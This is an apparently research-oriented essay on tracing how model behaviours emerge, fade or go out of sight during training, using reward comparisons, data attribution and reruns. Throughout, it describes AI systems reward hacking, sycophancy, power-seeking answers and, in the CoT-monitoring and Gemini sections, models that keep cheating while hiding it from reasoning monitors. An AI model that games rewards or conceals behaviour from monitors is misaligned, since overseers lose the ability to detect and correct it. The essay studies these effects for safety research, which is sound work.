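They tested whether the wording of the scenarios could explain the curve. Some prompts use openly harmful language, and such differences in wording explained about 15% of the variation in scores. When they removed from the scores the pattern that best predicted a harmful tone, the average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This is weak evidence, because the result would be guaranteed if they had first centred the scores around their averages. A better reason to discount wording is that every checkpoint received the same prompts.

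The toy model of RL from earlier suggests another explanation, in which the reward for a behaviour never changes. Suppose a habit succeeds half the time and nearly everything else the model tries at first fails. While the average reward is below 0.5, training strengthens the habit because it does better than average. Once a more reliable method lifts the average above 0.5, training weakens the habit. Power-seeking reasoning could follow a similar curve if it accompanied better-than-average answers early in RL and worse-than-average ones later. The training rollouts would show whether it did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures.

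The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 also had a lower rate after RL (22.4%) than after SFT (35.5%). The behaviour disappeared in seventeen scenarios and appeared in seven others. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints of the larger model, so we don't know whether its rate rose before it fell.

### An ability that hurts before it helps

Behaviours can reverse in pretraining too. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced one reversal to its causes. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and compared the scores the models gave the two names. Random guessing would be right half the time.

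Pythia 160M's accuracy began near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. Its prediction loss on ordinary text fell steadily around the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. In nine more runs with a different seed, data order or set of starting weights, accuracy also dropped below 50%, with an average low of 28%.

The dip came from attention heads that copy the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. When they replaced each head's output with its average output on prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference moved towards the right answer. When they changed only the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution followed the new name, so the heads copy names.

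In the finished model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. The share of its attention on the name's second mention rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. When the researchers copied this head's weights from the finished model into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The same copying raised accuracy to 89% in Pythia 410M and 81% in Pythia 1B.

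The same information could therefore be harmful at one checkpoint and necessary at another. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal representation of the second mention with random numbers of the same overall size. At step 2,000 this turned a preference for the wrong name into a slight preference for the right one. In the finished model it turned a preference for the right name into a preference for the wrong one. A researcher with only the early checkpoint would conclude, correctly for that checkpoint, that the model would do better without this representation.

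The prediction loss penalised the wrong name at every step, yet the model's preference for it grew, presumably because copying lowered the loss on other text by more than these mistakes raised it. A behaviour can therefore become more common early in training even though the training signal penalises it, if it comes with a generally useful ability.

It is unclear why copying developed first. Suppression may be useful only once a model has something to suppress, which would fit the order that Gao and Gao inferred from OLMo 2. Alternatively, the model may learn copying sooner from the text. Larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo 1B showed related reversals, but Dahiya and Blondin did not establish that these models use the same mechanism.

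### An ability that fades while the loss falls

A correct and useful strategy can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight labelled images and then a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept its label throughout training. A model could therefore either find the label in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or memorise each character's label. Both strategies gave the right answer on every training sequence.

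To tell them apart, the researchers randomly relabelled familiar characters as 0 or 1 in each sequence. Only a model that used the labels in the sequence could beat 50%. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on a separate test of memorised labels slowly improved. Accuracy on the training sequences was 100%, so it did not reveal the change.

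An earlier study by Chan and colleagues used the same settings and saw no decline, but it stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Anyone who relied on the shorter run would have wrongly concluded that this training favours in-context learning.

In-context learning faded more slowly when the data had more characters, or when some characters were moderately more common than others. When the imbalance was extreme, the model memorised from the start and in-context learning never appeared. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect, but a penalty on large weights reduced the fading. Singh and colleagues describe the decline as the opposite of grokking, because the more general solution gives way to the narrower one.

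*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a small mathematical model in which the two strategies compete but also help each other develop. In-context learning develops faster, but the other strategy, which depends more on the weights, has the long-run advantage. That advantage comes partly from the data. When the researchers matched the examples in the sequence to the one the model had to label, the advantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

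So the question of which strategy the loss favours is ambiguous, because one is quicker to learn and the other prevails if training continues. The order in which they appear shows only which is quicker. The finding may not carry over to large language models trained on ordinary text. Much of what a model has to look up in a passage, such as the name of a minor character, never occurs again, so memory can't replace looking it up. But when Singh and colleagues moved a step closer to language by replacing the images with word representations from the LLaMA models, in-context learning still faded whenever it emerged.

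### When the true score turns down

In RL, a reversal often comes from the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score, from the large reward model, rose at first and then fell. For RL, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

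gold score = d × (α − β ln d).

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), only about 2.7 times as far. Proxies trained on more ratings did better.

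Beigi and colleagues' coding runs show the same shape in a 2026 model, whose gold score peaked near step 100. A developer who stopped there might reasonably have concluded that the flawed tests were good enough. Until the two scores separate, honest success and exploiting the tests can both raise the reward, so the curves don't show which one training will eventually favour.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is another proxy, and optimising against it can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes adding such a monitor to the reward of coding agents to penalise planning to cheat. With light optimisation, the agents became more capable and better aligned. With heavier optimisation, they kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, so the monitor's score kept improving.

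### Behaviour that only goes out of sight

Google found a case of this by accident. In a small training run, the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so a penalty for shortcuts also affected that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, so these results don't describe the released Gemini 4 Argon.

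During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that happened without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

Together, these figures suggest that the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled while the number mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the first 100 were mentioned and 11 were silent, compared with about 80 mentioned and 46 silent among the later 126. The 61% drop in hacking terms is much larger, perhaps because the model mentioned a hack once where it had previously discussed it at length. Someone who plotted only those terms would have concluded that training was removing the hacking.

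In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single pair of runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since hacking might have increased anyway.

According to Google's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz suggests that monitoring is getting harder anyway, possibly in part because of indirect pressure. For example, training on the final answer might also change the reasoning that leads to it.

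A model's ability to control its written reasoning can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model.

### Telling fading from hiding

When a measured behaviour declines, the following checks can help to establish whether the model has lost it.

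| Check | If the behaviour faded | If it went out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the finished work without the reasoning | Hacks decline along with mentions of them | Hacks hold steady or increase |
| Repeat the run without the suspected pressure | The behaviour declines there too | It stays visible there |
| Change what the model believes about its grader | Little changes | The behaviour shifts with the belief |
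| Disable the component that seems to hold it back | It stays away | It returns |
| Give harder tasks that need written reasoning | It stays away | It reappears in the reasoning, or performance drops |
| Restore the old reward | It returns slowly or not at all | It returns quickly |

Judging the finished work is the easiest check, and it revealed the problem in Google's run. But it only detects behaviour that leaves evidence in the result, such as a rigged test. Changing o3's beliefs about the grader is a more informative way to study the fall in its reasoning about graders.

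Dahiya and Blondin disabled the suppressing head in the finished models by replacing its output with an average. This made the preference for the correct name much weaker, but the three sizes of model still chose correctly 78%, 90% and 99% of the time, so the early preference for the repeated name did not return. Either the models no longer had that preference, or other components were also suppressing it. Disabling a single component can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour but can't rule one out.

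Harder tasks are useful because hiding can make a model perform worse. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. A model with plenty of spare ability might hide without performing any worse.

Restoring the old reward is the hardest check to interpret, because a behaviour may return quickly only because it never fully went away, as in the coding model of Beigi and colleagues. A fair comparison needs a second model that hacks equally often at the start but was never rewarded for it. If hacking grows faster in the first model, that model has probably retained something that its visible hacking rate doesn't capture.

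For the Olmo 3 scenarios, two simpler checks come first. Alparslan and colleagues took one answer per scenario, with the model choosing the most likely token at each step. Under that method, a fall from 55% to 45% in the chance of a power-seeking answer could look like a fall from 100% to zero. Randomly sampling 50 answers per scenario would show how far the tendency fell. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their answers would have been cut off before reaching a plan, leaving the judge less to flag. Rerunning the final checkpoint with a higher limit would show whether this happened.

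## Testing the inference by comparing rewards and changing the training

A curve showing how a behaviour changes across checkpoints usually fits several explanations, and testing more checkpoints rarely narrows them down. Researchers with access to the training itself have better ways to do so. In increasing order of the resources required, they can compare the rewards of outputs with and without the behaviour, trace the behaviour to particular training examples, block something the behaviour may depend on, or train again with the suspected signal removed.

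### Comparing rewards on the same task

This test needs no new training because the outputs and their scores are already recorded during RL. For each of many tasks, researchers split the outputs by whether they show the behaviour and compare the two groups' average rewards.

The comparison has to stay within a task. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one. It adds a stock phrase to 80% of its easy answers and 20% of its hard ones, whether or not they succeed. If researchers pool equal numbers of attempts at the two tasks, answers with the phrase succeed 74% of the time and answers without it 26%, even though the phrase makes no difference within either task.

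OpenAI used this test to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

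The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This didn't show that training was responsible, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language, and a model might have mentioned goblins just by following them. But mentions had also increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training models to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit.

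OpenAI then used Codex to compare RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward with no tendency either way would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% is possible only with at least 21 (16 out of 21). A fair coin would land heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only 1.3% of the time.

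OpenAI gave that reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also turned up without the prompt. The company therefore tracked mentions over training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, from 0.02% to 0.06%. Transfer should produce this pattern if updates raise the logit of a rare word by the same amount in every context, because that multiplies the word's probability by about the same factor in each. A second reward that favoured goblins in ordinary conversation could have produced the same two curves, but only one reward had stood out in the audit.

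So the timing raised the suspicion, the reward comparison found the source, and the two curves supported transfer.

The habit then passed from one model to the next through fine-tuning data, because developers reuse outputs from RL as SFT examples. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

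OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Based on the figures above, retiring it could by itself remove about two thirds of the mentions without changing any weights. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it banned mentions of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". How often Codex mentions goblins under that instruction doesn't show what training taught the model.

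The audit compared outputs for the same task, but those outputs could differ in more than the word "goblin". Answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. To separate the two, researchers can replace "goblin" with a neutral word and score the edited answer. If the score drops, the reward drives the word directly; otherwise, the word is a by-product of the style. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, although it describes the reward as particularly high for creature metaphors.

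Editing also separates directly driven behaviours from instrumental ones, such as the coding model's habit of reading the test file. The comparison alone would not separate them, because both kinds would go with higher rewards.

### Tracing the training examples

Some behaviours come from data in which no single example shows them, so researchers have to work backwards from the behaviour to the data that caused it, which is the aim of data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as predicting that a model trained without certain examples would not show the behaviour. The only sure way to check the prediction is to train a model without those examples.

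Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did both with OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model almost never complied with the harmful requests in their test. After DPO, it complied 7.6% of the time when a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit, followed the request. Comparing the checkpoints pointed to DPO as the source, but the DPO data contained 378,341 pairs of answers.

To narrow this down, they passed a compliant answer and a refusal through the SFT model and took the difference between their average activations. Averaging this difference over 150 prompts gave a direction that represented the change in behaviour. They computed the same difference for the accepted and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the behaviour direction. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request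 and the rejected one refused.

They then changed 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The original model complied 7.6% of the time, and the table shows how often the new models did.

| Change | Top-ranked pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Swapping the answers in the top pairs cut compliance by 78%, but swapping them in random pairs also cut it by 35%, perhaps because contradictory examples weaken everything that DPO teaches. Swapping the top pairs therefore left compliance 67% lower than swapping random pairs did. Without the random swap as a control, one would attribute to the ranking an effect that any 30,000 swaps might produce.

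The same method failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through RL. But removing as many as 60,000 top-ranked pairs did not reduce the rate.

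A reward comparison would also have found no preference for agreement, since the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy came from which models had written the answers. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic. The reward that best explains such data is

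ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected writer would produce answer y. DPO therefore pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the first writer from the second, including traits that the answers don't visibly show. When the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the models' own rates.

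They confirmed the cause by reversing the labels. Training on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels on the same pairs gave 0.6%. Reversing the labels worked where filtering had failed because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough for the full effect.

### When an example matters

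Training data attribution methods usually give each example one score for the whole of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that an example's influence changes as the model develops and can reverse.

They showed this with a deep linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Early on, training on a dog improved its predictions about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later, training on the dog made those predictions worse, because the network was learning how mammals and birds differ.

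To measure influence at a given checkpoint, they look at many slightly different settings of the weights. If the settings with a lower loss on example i also tend to have a lower loss on example j, then i helps the model learn j. During a phase transition, the weights can follow either the old solution or the new one, which adds a term to this relationship:

p(1 − p) × Δ_i × Δ_j.

Here p is the probability of the new solution, and Δ_i and Δ_j are the differences in loss between the two solutions on examples i and j. The term is largest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.05, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, a fifth as large. An example can therefore have most of its influence during a short transition, especially if its loss differs a lot between the old and new solutions.

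Lee and colleagues tested this by retraining with an example removed only during a short window. The damage was greatest when the window covered the predicted peak. In a small language model, they gave extra weight to repeated patterns, which induction heads learn from. This made the heads form much faster if it began when they were starting to form than if it came earlier.

In the Pythia models, the influence of repeated patterns on one another began to change around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. The influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign early in training. Methods that add up an example's influence over the whole run could therefore give a score near zero to an example that had large but opposite effects at two stages.

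These results come from supervised learning, where removing an example leaves the later examples unchanged. In RL, the model produces its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that changing one observation therefore affects both how the model learns from later data and what that data is. For instance, removing an early successful hack could lead the model to attempt fewer hacks later. The paper therefore argues for attributing effects to an example as it occurred at a particular point in training, not to the example in general.

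Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in RL on a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from ten SFT examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the code word "QZXBT". It was then trained with RL for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing the code word. A good attribution method should have identified the rollouts that earned the bonus.

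The standard methods did four to five times better than chance at finding them. But a control that ranked training steps by the size of their updates, ignoring the behaviour, did about as well, and beat the best method on two of three seeds. The bonus had created differences in reward within groups of rollouts, and groups without such differences produce no update, so the methods had mostly found the steps at which the model learned anything. Among those steps, no method was clearly better than random.

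Nautiyal also tried to pick out individual rollouts. The score is the chance of ranking a rollout with the code word above one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. For one seed, the first set of samples scored 0.62, but a fresh set from the same checkpoint scored 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from guessing. A single attribution score from an RL run is therefore weak evidence.

One signal was consistent across all three seeds. The gradients for the code word pointed in the same direction as those for the behaviour, though this signal was weaker in the gradients for whole answers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also reports that only a few tokens in each document carry the relevant evidence. Scoring those tokens separately, instead of averaging over the whole text, improved the tracing of facts to documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

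### Blocking or supplying a prerequisite

If behaviour B needs behaviour A, preventing A should prevent B. Chen and colleagues tested this in BERT by penalising attention between grammatically linked words. At step 100,000, the ordinary model scored 0.74 on a grammar test and the penalised model scored 0.67. Comparing finished models would not have revealed the dependence, because the strength of this attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different seeds.

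They also tried the opposite, rewarding the attention throughout training. The grammar score stayed at 0.74, but the prediction loss was much worse (2.39 against 1.77). Grammatical ability may need only a certain level of the attention, after which more of it crowds out other things.

The timing of the block mattered too. When the penalty was lifted at step 3,000, the model did slightly better at step 100,000 than one trained without it, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. If the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden increase in this attention never happened. The worst results came from lifting it at around step 6,000, when the penalised model was learning an alternative strategy. A blocked model can therefore fail at B because the block damaged it, even if B doesn't need A, so researchers should also check abilities unrelated to A.

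Another test is to supply A instead of blocking it. If B depends on A, a model that has A from the start should learn B sooner. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this in a small two-layer network by fixing some of its activations at ideal values throughout training. The network's sudden improvement on its task normally came after about 200,000 steps, but it came after about 75,000 when the first layer's part of the computation was supplied. The researchers concluded that the jump depended on three components: the first layer's marking of each token with the one before it, matching the current token to those marks, and copying the right label to the output.

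This also separated two causes of delay that look the same on a curve. Adding image classes and adding possible labels both delayed the jump, but more classes made matching slower to learn, while more labels made copying slower to learn.

Blocking a component only in the finished model can hide its role. In this network, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single induction head barely changed it, because the remaining heads did the same job. The order in which heads formed was also a poor guide to how fast each could learn. The second head to form in the full network was the third slowest when it trained as the only head in its layer. The researchers suggest that the first head may have helped it form.

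Strategies can help each other even while they compete, as in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Blocking an early strategy could then delay the one that eventually replaces it, which would make the early one look like a prerequisite.

### Training again without the signal

The most direct test is to repeat the training without the suspected signal. A full rerun tests the signal's effect over the whole of training. Branching from a saved checkpoint, as Beigi and colleagues did with their coding model, takes less compute but tests only the signal's effect after that checkpoint.

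Nautiyal gives an example from a slightly earlier version of the code word experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout RL. Retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus lowered the use of the code word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random made no difference on any seed, so the drop did not come simply from training on less data.

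Running the recipe with several seeds is just as important. Nautiyal's three main runs used the same recipe with the bonus in place, and they ended up using the code word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. If someone ran the original recipe once and got 100%, then removed the bonus and got 40%, the bonus would seem to have a large effect, although two runs of the unchanged recipe can differ by as much.

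If removing the signal had no effect, then with three runs of each kind, all the runs without it would score below all the runs with it 1 time in 20. With five of each, this would happen 1 time in 252. Researchers who can't do that many large runs can use small ones to choose what to test, as Deng and colleagues did with their simulator. If they can't retrain at all, they can plant opposite beliefs about the grader in the model, although this measures what the model responds to now, not what in training produced that response.

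Removing a reward can also delay a behaviour instead of preventing it. A rerun that stops at the point where the behaviour originally appeared would miss a later onset, so the rerun should continue well beyond that point.

If a behaviour disappears when a reward is removed from training, that doesn't show that the reward scored the behaviour directly. If OpenAI had repeated RL without the Nerdy reward and the goblins had disappeared, the rerun would have shown that the reward was responsible, but the reward might still have favoured playfulness rather than goblins themselves. Editing individual answers and comparing their rewards would show what the reward scored.

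### When another signal supports the same behaviour

Removing a signal may change little because a second one is enough to sustain the behaviour. In an invented example, two rewards both favour flattery:

| Rewards in training | Answers with flattery |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Only the first | 55% |
| Only the second | 54% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing either reward alone lowers flattery by only 5 or 6 points, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Only a run without both shows that together they account for nearly all the flattery.

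This happened in one of Nautiyal's runs. Removing the rollouts with the bonus lowered use of the code word by 35 percentage points, to about 65%. Use stayed that high because the ten SFT examples had already taught the association. The 35-point drop measures what the bonus added to the effect of those examples.

The preference data for Olmo 3 also contained two sources of sycophancy. One was the pairs written by the two Qwen models, and the other was a similar number of pairs for which GPT-4.1 had chosen between answers from 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately, the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than the full dataset, and the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. Removing the Qwen pairs would therefore have left some sycophancy, possibly because larger models, which tend to be more sycophantic, wrote more of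 the answers that GPT-4.1 preferred.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar case. Examples that taught models to reject false claims also made them reject some true ones. Removing these examples reduced the problem, and so did adding examples in which the model accepted true claims. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. But removing a separate dataset, coconot, from the mixture also lowered the background rate of rejections, so the examples about false claims were not the only source.

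The goblins could be another case. Because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, a later model with fewer goblins won't show how much each change contributed. Separating the two effects would take one run without the reward on the old data, and another with the reward on filtered data.

### How much each kind of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these tests. To judge whether a particular reward made a behaviour grow, start with the odds before the test and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

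new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the reward is responsible ÷ probability of the result if something else is).

The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Result | If the reward is responsible | If something else is | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears before another one | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| It earns more reward on the same task | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
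| It falls when the reward is removed, but not in the control | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

An early onset is only slightly more likely if the reward is responsible for the behaviour, because a high starting rate or an easy skill can also cause one. A fall in the behaviour after the reward is removed is hard to explain otherwise. Starting from even odds, the early onset and the fall together give odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93%, that the reward is responsible, compared with 90% from the fall alone. If the behaviour persists after removal, the probability is 10%, or 14% with the early onset included.

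Seeing the same order in five seeds is probably little more evidence than seeing it in one, because all five runs start from the same model. If the order came from that model's starting rates, every run would probably show it. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each seed, which gives 88%, would require the five results to be independent under each explanation.

The possibility of a second signal weakens a negative result, where the behaviour persists after the reward is removed, far more than a positive one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another signal would sustain the behaviour on its own, in which case removing the reward lowers the behaviour only 10% of the time. If the reward is responsible, the behaviour then falls after removal in 66% of cases instead of 90%. A fall still raises the probability that the reward is responsible from 50% to 87%. If the behaviour persists, that probability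 drops to 27%, compared with 10% if no second signal were possible, so it would be worth removing the other signal as well before concluding that the reward isn't responsible.
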